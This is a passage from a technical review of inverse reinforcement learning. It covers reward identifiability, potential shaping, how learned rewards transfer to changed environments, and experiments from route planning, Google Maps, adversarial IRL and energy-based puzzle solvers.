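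Joshi and colleagues explain that this method can be adapted to question answering by using each candidate reward as a feature. The adapted version needs on the order of log|R|/ε² examples. Their own method needs fewer by a factor of 1/ε when the demonstrator is always correct, and it goes through the data only once. When the demonstrator makes mistakes, it can also need on the order of 1/ε² examples.

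### New questions from the same source

The guarantee for new questions assumes that they come from the same distribution as the training questions. Suppose two rewards agree about arithmetic and disagree about geometry. Arithmetic demonstrations can't distinguish them, so a learner trained only on arithmetic has no basis for choosing between them in geometry. This can happen with a class of only two rewards, so a small class doesn't guarantee transfer. The theorem therefore doesn't directly support Ng and Russell's claim about transfer.

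The limit on mistakes holds for any sequence of questions, even one that switches from arithmetic to geometry halfway through. With 100 candidates, the learner would make at most six mistakes in total, provided it receives a correct demonstration after every question. However, all six mistakes could be on the geometry questions.

The learner also never settles on one reward. In the example with r₀ and r₀₁, both rewards accept every answer the learner gives and every answer it sees, so their weights stay equal even after a million demonstrations. The learner answers perfectly without finding out which reward is correct. Joshi and colleagues distinguish this from inverse reinforcement learning and argue that, in their setting, demonstrations alone can't identify the true reward. Their result shows that it helps to assume correctness has a simple description, but not that one should first infer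 that description and then optimise it.

The method as written is impractical for neural networks because it stores a weight for every candidate, and even a network with ten 32-bit parameters has about 10⁹⁶ possible settings. The learner must also find the answer with the most votes, which is hard when the answers are long texts.

Practical methods train a single reward network instead. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, describes one that alternates between training the network to distinguish expert answers from the language model's and training the language model to answer more like the expert. The model's answers replace the missing bad examples, although some may be correct answers that the expert didn't give. Joshi and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this approach.

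### When the class or the demonstrator is wrong

*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) extends the analysis to infinite classes by replacing the logarithm of the class size with a measure of how many mistakes an adversary could force. It also covers the case where no candidate is entirely right, using *regret*, which is the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number of questions on which the best candidate has the wrong set of acceptable answers.

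If the learner sees only one correct answer per question, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of questions, even with just three candidates. If it also finds out whether its own answer was correct, one method's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions. If it sees every acceptable answer, its regret with the same three candidates stays below a constant. Demonstrations alone are therefore an unreliable way to learn an evaluator if the true one might lie outside the class, and information about wrong answers makes a large difference.

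Pour and colleagues also object to Joshi and colleagues' definition of regret in this case, which compares the learner with the candidate that accepts the most demonstrated answers. A candidate can do well on this measure even if it also accepts many wrong answers, and the evaluator that approves every answer would get a perfect score.

In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) keep the true reward in the class but let the demonstrator make mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the demonstrator gives the correct one 52% of the time. A learner that gives a single answer needs on the order of 10,000 demonstrations to come within one percentage point of the demonstrator, because it has to work out which answer is slightly more common. A learner that may give two answers needs no demonstrations, because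 it can return both.

This pattern provably holds in general. With an imperfect demonstrator, the number of examples needed can grow as 1/ε² if the learner must give a single answer, but it grows only as 1/ε if the learner may give two or more and is judged by the best one. Allowing k answers also divides the log|R| part of the requirement by log k, though this benefit can disappear if one policy has to match the demonstrator under every candidate reward at once. These savings come from giving more answers, not from a simpler objective, and someone who needs a single answer still has to find the good one in the list.

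## Whether behaviour reveals an objective that transfers

Unlike the weighted vote, a learner that will use its inferred reward to plan in a changed environment has to settle on one reward, but many rewards fit the same behaviour.

A reward of zero everywhere is like the evaluator that approves everything. It makes every policy optimal, so it gives the planner no guidance in a new environment.

Requiring the expert's policy to be the only best one rules out the zero reward but leaves infinitely many others. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a large family of them. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a *potential*, and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s', where γ is the discount factor. Over a run through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

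[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The total for every policy that starts in s₀ therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. This change is *potential shaping*. The paper also proves that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change is safe without further assumptions about the environment.

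Economists have the same problem when they infer people's preferences from their choices over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces proofs of it in both fields back to 1993. Economists also have a similar reason for inferring preferences. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a forecaster needs to know what people want as well as what they do.

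### A reward that remembers the old wiring

Suppose a robot stands in a hall with two buttons. The red one takes it to the kitchen and the blue one to the cellar, and from either room its next step returns it to the hall. The true reward is 1 for each step that starts in the kitchen and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9, so an expert always presses red. Now give the kitchen a potential of 10 and the other two places 0, and record the shaped reward by state and action:

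| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red in the hall | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Press blue in the hall | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Leave the kitchen | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| Leave the cellar | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the shaped reward, a trip to the kitchen and back is worth 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9, the same as with the true reward. A trip to the cellar is worth 0 with either.

If an electrician swaps the wires, red leads to the cellar and blue to the kitchen. The shaped reward still gives 9 for pressing red, but no penalty on the return trip now cancels it. Pressing blue is worth 0.9 × (−9) = −8.1. A planner with a perfect map of the new wiring will therefore press red and visit the cellar forever. Any kitchen potential above 0.5 has this effect, and the expert behaves the same way under the old wiring for all such potentials.

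If the learner had stored the shaping as a function of the destination, the reward of 9 would have moved to the blue button along with the kitchen. The problem comes from folding the old destination into the reward for the button, not from the shaping itself. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason why learned rewards can fail when the dynamics change.

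The last column shows the extreme case, where the potential is the optimal value function and the resulting reward is the optimal advantage function. Its only non-zero entry is a penalty for pressing blue. This reward is valid for the original machine, but it amounts to the policy "press red", so it fails in the same way when the wires change. Fu and colleagues call such a reward "entangled" with the dynamics.

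Preferring short rewards doesn't help here. Written as a table over states and actions, the advantage has one non-zero entry, while the true reward has two, one for each button the robot could press in the kitchen. If the learner could attach rewards to actions, a penalty on non-zero entries, like the one Ng and Russell used, would favour the disguised policy over the true reward.

### How much a noisy expert gives away

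Most theorems on this subject assume an expert who gets a small bonus for randomness (*entropy regularisation*). Such an expert takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so its choices also show how much better one action is than another. Even so, Cao and colleagues prove that a complete record of its policy π leaves a free number for every state. The rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

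f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the next state)

where λ is the size of the randomness bonus and v is any function of the state. In the 10 by 10 grid with four moves, a reward table has 400 entries. The policy supplies 300 independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each square add up to 1, and the other 100 stay free.

Setting v to zero leaves the reward λ log π. Anyone who has cloned the expert's policy can therefore take its logarithm and get a reward that fits perfectly, without learning anything new about the expert's aims. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this log-policy as a standard representative of the family of rewards.

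Researchers often pick one member of the family by convention. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two conventions, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. A convention gives a unique answer, but not necessarily the right one. For example, economists often set the reward of one reference action to zero in every state. If pressing blue is the reference action, the robot's reward becomes 0.9 for pressing red in the hall and 0 for everything else, so the robot again goes to the cellar after the rewiring.

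### Ambiguity by type of data

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, leave undetermined about the reward function. They let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
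| The optimal value of every action | How the reward is spread over possible next states, if the average stays the same |
| A noisy expert's policy | The same, plus potential shaping |
| A perfect expert's policy, showing every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; rewards for unreachable steps |
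| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

Comparisons of fragments reveal the objective well because they can include single steps, and because how often a judge makes mistakes shows how much better one fragment is than the other. The second reason holds only if the judge's errors follow the assumed formula. Perfectly consistent comparisons reveal less because they only rank the fragments.

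Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the environment stays the same, because all the rewards that fit lead to the same optimal policies, but it can become serious if the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 10 and −8, so an expert would behave the same way under either pair. If the odds change to 90:10 in favour of the first state, the averages become 1 and 8.2.

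Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any average rewards assigned to the state-action pairs whose dynamics have changed, some reward function has those averages in the new environment and still fits the old data. This holds even if the data included the optimal value of every action. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the next state. If they can't, this ambiguity disappears, but the ambiguity from reward shaping remains.

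### Restricting the reward to states

If the learner can attach rewards only to states, both buttons in the hall must earn the same reward. The kitchen and the cellar must then have equal potentials, because any difference would give the buttons different rewards. The kitchen's learned reward therefore exceeds the cellar's by exactly 1, and the robot still acts correctly when the wires are swapped.

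It may not work after every change, however. Giving the hall a potential of −10 produces rewards of 10 for the hall, −8 for the kitchen and −9 for the cellar, which also fit the expert's behaviour. If the new machine has a third button that lets the robot wait in the hall, the robot will wait there forever because it collects 10 per step, although the true reward for waiting is 0.

Fu and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. They count two states as linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If chains of these links connect all the states, and the true reward depends only on the state, then any state-only reward that fits the noisy expert equals the true reward plus a constant. Here the hall links the kitchen to the cellar, but no state leads to both the hall and one of the rooms. A wait button on the original machine would have linked the hall to the rooms.

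They also prove a converse. If the true reward depends only on the state, then a learned reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must also depend only on the state. This restriction is a problem when the expert cares about actions. For example, a state-only reward can't represent a driver's dislike of braking hard unless the state records the braking.

### Watching the expert in several places

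A second expert, working with the swapped wires, also reveals which room is the goal. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an intuitive test for this. The reward stays ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same shaped reward. Raising the kitchen's potential adds to the red button's reward on the original machine and to the blue button's on the other. These changes can't match, so the learner must keep the potentials of the kitchen and the cellar equal. The hall's potential can still vary, because neither expert could wait there.

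Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two noisy experts with the same reward identifies it up to an added constant, if their environments differ enough to rule out any other reward that fits both experts' behaviour. Different discount factors can also work. A patient expert and an impatient one weigh the future differently, which helps separate the reward for a step from the value of what follows.

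These results assume complete knowledge of both policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the guarantee can fail badly with finite data. In its example, an agent moves between two states and earns a reward in one of them. In the first environment, its actions have no effect. In the second, one action in one state changes the odds of moving between states by a small amount β. For any β above zero, the two environments technically suffice to identify the reward. But when β is tiny, the exact opposite of the true reward explains both experts almost perfectly, because neither has much influence over where it goes. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the rewarding state, this learned reward encourages it to leave.

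They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ that measures how differently two environments hide the reward. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε = ε̂ / (C sin²(θ/2))

where C depends on the problem. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound about four times as large. The bound can be very loose, and for the usual kind of randomness bonus it grows exponentially as the expert becomes more deterministic. A companion theorem covers a single expert and guarantees approximate transfer only to environments close to the original.

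The experiments used a grid with wind that pushes the agent off course. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The researchers then tested the learned reward with a south wind and with the action labels shifted. Transfer improved as the training winds grew stronger and the angle between the environments increased.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose which environments to watch the expert in. The learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one whose demonstrations would add the most information about it. With n rounds of demonstrations, the loss across these environments shrinks roughly as 1/n, regardless of how many environments there are. This guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted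 sum of known features and that the expert's degree of randomness is known. The method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

Varied demonstrations could also help a generator that takes a description of the environment as an extra input. The theorems show that an inferred reward can transfer under these conditions, but they don't compare it with such a generator trained on the same data.

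### Experts who plan badly

All of this assumes that the expert pursues its reward well, or with random errors of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption and describe a person as a reward together with a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. Someone who always presses red might want the kitchen and plan well, want the cellar and always choose the worst option, or want nothing and press red out of habit.

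Observing the person in more environments doesn't settle what objective, if any, explains their behaviour. If they switch to blue after the rewiring, their choices also fit someone who wants the cellar and always chooses badly. The observer can also explain the switch by replacing the old habit with a longer one that covers both machines.

Preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour is not enough to identify the reward behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward. Running the shortest pair that fits the behaviour produces the policy, and a few extra lines convert the policy into a planner that follows it whatever the reward, with a reward of zero. A few different lines produce a reward for doing whatever the policy does, with a planner that looks one step ahead. In any reasonable programming language,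 these useless pairs are therefore almost as short as the shortest one. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also gives a pair of similar length, whose reward is the opposite of the original.

They then argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is much longer. It has to specify every bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. This conjecture is the part of the argument that critics have attacked.

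One reply is that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics. A physicist could explain every recorded event by a law stating that exactly those events happen, with no initial conditions. That explanation is also only slightly longer than the shortest, yet few people draw that conclusion about physics. If people's behaviour really does come from wants and a flawed planner, the reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the shortest. The useless pairs would then be slightly longer, since they have to generate the policy first.

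Defenders of the original argument reply that physics probably does run on simple laws, while a brain may contain no separate reward for a short program to find. An observer can predict someone's behaviour without separating out a reward, but has to separate it to help them get what they want. Armstrong added in the discussion that a couple of bits of information would rule out the specific useless pairs, but others almost as bad would replace them.

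The critics have a good case that a complex reward needn't rank below a useless one. But a difference of a few lines of code, which could change with the programming language, is a weak basis for deciding whether someone wants a thing or its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs assumptions, which observation can't supply, about what people want or how they plan.

Practical methods already make such assumptions. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers have tried to improve them by adding known biases by hand or by learning the planner from data. Small errors may do limited damage, since Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, as well as Villin and colleagues, extend their guarantees to imperfect experts, with an extra loss that depends on how far the experts fall short. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning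 Horizons* (2024) shows that if the learner assumes the wrong discount factors, the set of rewards that fit may not include the true one. With many different experts, only a narrow range of discount factors fits, which makes the mistake easier to detect.

An expert who is still learning the task reveals even less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an expert whose average shortfall shrinks to zero over time. Without stronger assumptions, an observer can find out only which action the expert prefers in each state, so the observer again recovers only a policy.

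## Experiments that recover a reward and use it in new places

Despite this ambiguity, researchers have used inferred rewards to plan routes on new maps and to retrain damaged robots. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual reason for expecting this to work. Behavioural cloning might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for the features that made the expert's route attractive, which other places may share. The experiments mostly support this explanation, but they rarely give the imitator the same information as the planner.

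### Learning a cost map

Mobile robots often have separate software for perception and planning. The perception software describes each patch of ground, and the planner finds the path with the lowest total cost. Engineers used to turn these descriptions into costs by hand, adjusting the numbers until the robot behaved well. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) learned the costs from example paths instead.

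The cost of each map cell is a weighted sum of its features, such as its colour or height. Training repeats three steps:

1. Temporarily lower the cost of cells that the teacher's path avoids, so that wrong paths look better than they are.
2. Find the cheapest path with A*, a standard route-finding algorithm.
3. Raise the cost of features that are more common on this path than on the teacher's, and lower the cost of features that are less common.

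Because of the temporary discount, the teacher's path has to beat other paths by a margin, which is larger for paths that differ more from it.

In one experiment, a planner learned from a single example path on a satellite image and then planned paths in a separate area. Its paths kept to roads when the example followed a road, and stayed under trees when the example did. In another experiment, which used laser readings from a helicopter, the planned paths in new areas avoided buildings and grass and often matched the teacher's.

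For comparison, Ratliff and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the teacher's next move from the same local features, plus the distance and direction to the goal. It predicted 70–85% of moves correctly, but its paths were poor. Even at 85% accuracy, the chance of getting 20 moves in a row right is about 4% if the errors are independent. The classifier's task was also harder because its terrain features covered only the ground nearby, while A* had costs for the whole area and could plan around a distant building.

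Another cost map was trained on areas that a person had labelled as low, medium or high cost. The map looked right, but its paths were much worse than those from maximum margin planning. This method also combined an evaluator with a planner, so having an evaluator wasn't enough to produce good paths. Training the costs on the paths they produced helped.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Taxi drivers don't always take the best route, so there may be no reward that makes every recorded trip optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that drivers are more likely to take better routes:

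P(path) = exp(reward(path)) / Z

The reward of a path is the sum of the rewards of its road segments. Dividing by Z, the sum of exp(reward) over all possible paths, makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one of two routes has a reward higher by 1, drivers take it about 2.7 times as often as the other, or on 73% of trips. When actions have random effects, the method uses an approximation that also multiplies by the probability of each transition.

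Many distributions over paths match the average features of the drivers' trips, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. This formula gives the one with the most *entropy*, meaning the most spread out, so it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages. Training adjusts the weights until the model's averages match the drivers'. If drivers average five miles of interstate per trip and the model averages three, training raises the reward for interstate miles.

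The data came from 25 taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which the researchers described with 22 features. They trained the models on about 1,850 trips and tested them on 7,403 others, giving each model the trip's start and destination.

| Model | Average distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
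|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Probabilities for each turn | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The model in the third row applies an exponential formula to each turn instead of the whole route. If three routes are equally good and two of them start on the same road, this model gives those two a probability of 25% each and the other 50%. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

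One short list of weights worked for every destination, which fits the claim that preferences are succinct. But all four models planned on the complete road network, and the experiment didn't test a cloned policy. The test trips also came from the same drivers and city as the training trips, so the experiment shows generalisation to new trips on the same road network.

### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) applied related methods to a road network with 200 million states, using about 110 million training routes. It compared the result with a planner that used predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The share of routes that exactly matched the user's rose from 42.8% to 49.6% for driving worldwide, a relative gain of about 16%. For two-wheelers such as mopeds, in nine metropolitan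 areas, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative gain of about 24%.

Barnes and colleagues favour learning rewards when destinations vary because a table of rewards is smaller than a table of policies. With S states and A actions, the reward table needs about S × A entries, and a new destination changes only the reward at that destination. A table of policies for every destination needs about S × S × A entries. For the 10 by 10 grid, that is 400 entries for rewards and 40,000 for policies. A policy network that took the destination as an input could narrow the difference by sharing what it learned between destinations, but they didn't test one. They also preferred rewards because a server can compute them in advance, store them and run a fast graph search for each request, whereas a learned policy would have to run at every step of every route.

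The learned reward was far from succinct, however. The best version had 360 million parameters, nearly all of them separate adjustments for individual road segments. In the nine metropolitan areas, accuracy for driving was as follows:

| Planner's costs | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Learned linear function of road features | 45.5% |
| Neural network on road features | 46.3% |
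| Neural network plus an adjustment for each segment | 50.3% |

More than half of the gain over the hand-tuned costs therefore came from the adjustments for individual segments. Some of these correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a usable road as private because of a gate that never closes, and the model learned a large positive adjustment for it. This correction helps with any trip past that gate but not with roads on another map. Each region's model was also less accurate in other regions, which the researchers attribute to local preferences.

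Potential shaping does little harm in this setting. Without discounting, it adds the same amount to every route between two given points, so it doesn't change which route is best, even for a new destination or after a road closes.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

A route planner has a map to search, but a walking robot seldom has an exact model of how its body will move. The method that Fu and colleagues introduced, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore learns a reward and a policy together by trial and error. A *discriminator* estimates the probability that a step came from the expert and not from the current policy:

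D(s, a, s') = exp(f(s, a, s')) / (exp(f(s, a, s')) + π(a|s))

Here f is a learned score for taking action a in state s and arriving in s', and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes that action. If f is 0 and the policy takes the action 25% of the time, D is 1 / 1.25, or 0.8. If the policy always takes it, D is 0.5. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy and record what it does.
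2. Adjust f to make D higher on the expert's steps and lower on the policy's.
3. Give the policy a reward of log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s).
4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning.

When the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, so f equals log π. An unrestricted f therefore ends up as the expert's log-policy, which doesn't transfer. To avoid this, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

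f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The terms with h have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb the part of the score that depends on the old environment. After training, one discards h and uses g as the reward to train a new policy in the new environment. If actions have predictable effects and the true reward depends only on the state, perfectly trained g and h equal the true reward and the optimal value function, each plus a constant. Otherwise, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, the split is only approximate.

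The researchers first tried random environments with 16 states, one of which had a reward. The state-only version recovered the true reward and performed optimally after they changed the transitions. When they let g depend on the action as well, the method performed only slightly better than acting at random.

They then ran two larger tests. In a maze, the agent had to go left around a wall during training and right around it during testing. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. The imitation baseline was *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which also trains a policy against a discriminator. A perfectly trained GAIL discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, which leaves no reward to reuse. The researchers therefore transferred GAIL's policy unchanged. The scores are averages over five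 runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reward on states only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| Adversarial reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL policy, transferred unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the true reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. The ant learned to turn around and crawl forwards on its hind legs, although the original expert had run sideways. The ant still scored less than half of what it did with the true reward, so the learned reward was either imperfect or harder to optimise.

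Comparing the reward learner with GAIL is somewhat unfair, because only the reward learner could practise in the new environment. But the agent trained with a reward on states and actions could practise there too, and it still failed. That reward favoured the agent's old path through the maze, which the wall now blocked. Practice alone therefore can't explain why the state-only reward succeeded.

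When the environment stayed the same, learning a reward made little difference. Fu and colleagues gave each method 50 demonstrations on four standard tasks. On the undamaged ant, GAIL scored 1,359 and the adversarial reward based on states and actions scored 1,239. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, GAIL scored 1,643 and the same adversarial reward scored 1,840. The state-only reward scored 892 on Half-Cheetah, so the restriction that helps with transfer can lower scores in the original environment.

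The experts in all these tests were policies trained on the true reward, so the results don't show how well the method works with human experts who plan badly.

### When cloning does as well

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, compared cloning with inverse reinforcement learning directly, first in theory and then in experiments. They prove that a clone's expected shortfall compared with the expert is at most

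2CRε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is how often the clone disagrees with the expert and R is the largest possible reward in absolute value. C is 1 if the training states are as common in the data as they are when the expert acts. The corresponding bound for one reward-learning algorithm has an additional error term and a constant that may be much larger than 1. They conclude that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds errors.

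This is weak evidence for cloning because both bounds are upper limits. With γ = 0.99, C = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound for cloning is larger than the worst possible shortfall when the clone disagrees with the expert more than 1% of the time. The bound for reward learning also applies to the shortfall on the learned reward, not the true one.

The experiments used 100 randomly generated environments with 50–100 states and 5–10 actions. The learners saw one expert run of 50 to 500 steps. A classifier copied the expert's actions, while two reward-learning algorithms inferred a reward and passed it to an exact planner. The outcome depended on the true reward:

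- **A random reward for every state and action.** Cloning did better as the demonstrations got longer.
- **A sparse reward, on at most one in 50 state-action pairs.** Reward learning improved, while cloning got slightly worse and had trouble with short demonstrations.
- **A random reward for every state, whatever the action.** Reward learning improved further and beat cloning.

Piot and colleagues then created 50 altered versions of each environment, changing the probabilities of moving between states but not which moves were possible. They also ran the original expert's policy in these versions to see how a perfect clone would perform. When every state-action pair had its own reward, the old policy still worked fairly well and cloning remained the better choice. With sparse or state-only rewards and enough data, the reward learners beat the original expert's policy.

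This fits the argument from simplicity. In an environment with 75 states and seven actions, a separate reward for each state-action pair means 525 numbers, while a policy needs only 75 choices. A sparse reward has at most about ten non-zero entries. But the type of reward also affects how much planning matters. If every action has its own immediate reward, a mistake may have little effect on later rewards, whereas with a sparse reward one wrong turn can put the agent far from any reward.

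The planner also had the complete transition probabilities, including the new ones after each change. The classifier had only the expert's run and stored a separate entry for each state, so it had no information about states the expert never visited. The tests weighted all starting states equally, including the unvisited ones, which helped the reward learners. They still lost when the reward was complicated, so knowing the dynamics wasn't enough by itself.

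### Three sources of advantage

If reward learning does better in these studies, it could be because the reward is a simpler target, because the learner knows the dynamics, or because interaction lets the learner recover from its mistakes. Only the first explanation would support the claim that objectives are easier to learn than solutions.

Knowing the dynamics helps a lot when the environment changes. In the grid example, the gap in the wall moves and only the planner has the new map. A fairer comparison would use an imitation policy that takes the map as an input and trains on many maps. Of the methods tested in these studies, the classifier that Ratliff and colleagues tested comes closest to this, but its inputs were only local features.

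Interaction helps because a clone's mistakes can accumulate. Suppose a clone has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and a mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar from which it never recovers. On average, it spends about half a step off course in a run of 10 steps and about 37 steps off course in a run of 100. Barnes and colleagues cite a theorem that the loss from cloning can grow with the square of the length of the run. A learner that practises in the environment sees where its own mistakes lead and can learn to correct them.

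An advantage over plain cloning on long tasks may come from practice or correction during training, even if the reward is no simpler than the policy. Neither requires a transferable reward. Like adversarial reward learning, GAIL lets the learner practise during training, and the two did about equally well when the environment stayed the same. DAgger has the expert correct the learner.

| Study | What changed at test time | Direct imitator | What else the reward learner had |
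|---|---|---|---|
| Ratliff and colleagues | Area of the map | Next-move classifier | Features of the whole area and a planner |
| Ziebart and colleagues | Journeys | None | The road network and a planner |
| Barnes and colleagues | Journeys; region in one test | None | The road network and a planner |
| Fu and colleagues | Walls or legs | GAIL policy, unchanged | Practice in the new environment |
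| Piot and colleagues | Transition probabilities | Classifier | The new probabilities and a planner |

The best evidence that a simpler target helps comes from comparisons between reward learners, since these hold the other advantages of learning a reward fixed. Piot and colleagues gave the planner the same kind of information for all three types of reward, and reward learning did best with the simpler ones. Fu and colleagues trained policies in the new environment on both versions of the adversarial reward, but only the state-only version transferred. Their result is as much evidence for separating the reward from the old dynamics as for making it simpler.

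### Results from 2025 and 2026

The disabled ant is still a standard example of transfer, and the 2026 review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses it. Recent work has focused on which reward to use when several fit the demonstrations, and on where to collect demonstrations.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) plans with the centroid (a kind of average) of the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. One baseline is a clone that copies the expert in states the expert visited and acts at random elsewhere. In a new environment, the clone's behaviour could be "quite meaningless", even if it started in the same state as the expert. This is a failure of cloning, but the baseline is weak because it acts at random in new states, where a neural network might generalise from similar ones.

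The active method of Villin and colleagues is probably the most encouraging recent result for transfer. It needs significantly fewer demonstrations because it chooses where to observe the expert. However, it requires access to the expert under several sets of dynamics, which someone with recordings from a single place wouldn't have.

Dai and Du describe a way to handle new tasks without retraining. A system learns an energy function for plausible robot paths, then adds energy functions for a new destination and new obstacles. The energy functions must be accurate and correctly scaled relative to each other, and the search must be able to find a good path.

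*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mathematically separates two of the sources of advantage. Its example is a car that learns from drivers on a closed test track and then has to drive in a city. The car's error in the city comes partly from estimating the reward on the track and partly from having limited data about how city traffic responds to its actions. More demonstrations on the track can reduce the first error but not the second.

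## Learned energy functions tested on harder and larger puzzles

Puzzles make evaluators and generators easier to compare. Whether a Sudoku grid is correct depends only on the clues and the digits, so neither method can have extra information about an environment. But a system that searches for a low-energy answer still computes for longer on each puzzle than a network that answers in a single pass, so a fair test needs baselines that also compute repeatedly, without an energy function.

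### Training an energy by descending it

Du and colleagues followed their argument about 3-SAT with experiments on a system called IREM (*iterative reasoning as energy minimisation*). A network computes the energy E(x, y), and training repeats four steps:

1. Start from a random answer, or from one that an earlier search produced.
2. Move the answer downhill five times, each time replacing y with y − λ∇E(x, y), where ∇E is the slope of the energy with respect to the answer and λ sets the length of the step.
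3. Measure the squared distance between the final y and the correct answer.
4. Adjust the network so that the last step lands closer.

At test time, the search starts from a random answer and continues until the energy stops changing, so it can take more steps on harder problems. Reusing old answers in training prepares the network for these longer searches. Training without this reuse raised the error on a shortest-path task from 0.0287 to 0.0491.

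This procedure checks only where the descent ends, so it doesn't require the network to evaluate wrong answers. The regression energy ½ ‖G(x) − y‖², which is just a generator G rewritten as an energy, would meet the same requirement, because with a step size of λ = 1, a single step from any starting point lands exactly on G(x). IREM's energies do rise with distance from the correct answer, but so would the regression energy.

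The models compared with IREM had roughly as many parameters as it did, and included a feedforward network, which answers in one pass, and an LSTM, a standard recurrent network. All the iterative methods used five steps in training. The graph tasks used up to 10 nodes in training and 15 in the harder test. For the other tasks, "harder" meant larger numbers for the addition task, more complex matrices for matrix completion (filling in missing entries), and matrices whose inverses are more sensitive to small errors for matrix inversion. The figures are mean squared errors.

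| Task | Feedforward, familiar | Feedforward, harder | LSTM, harder | IREM, familiar | IREM, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.0448 | 0.7029 | 2.6133 | 0.0003 | 0.0021 |
| Matrix completion | 0.0203 | 0.2720 | 0.3285 | 0.0183 | 0.2074 |
| Matrix inversion | 0.0112 | 0.2150 | 0.2123 | 0.0108 | 0.2083 |
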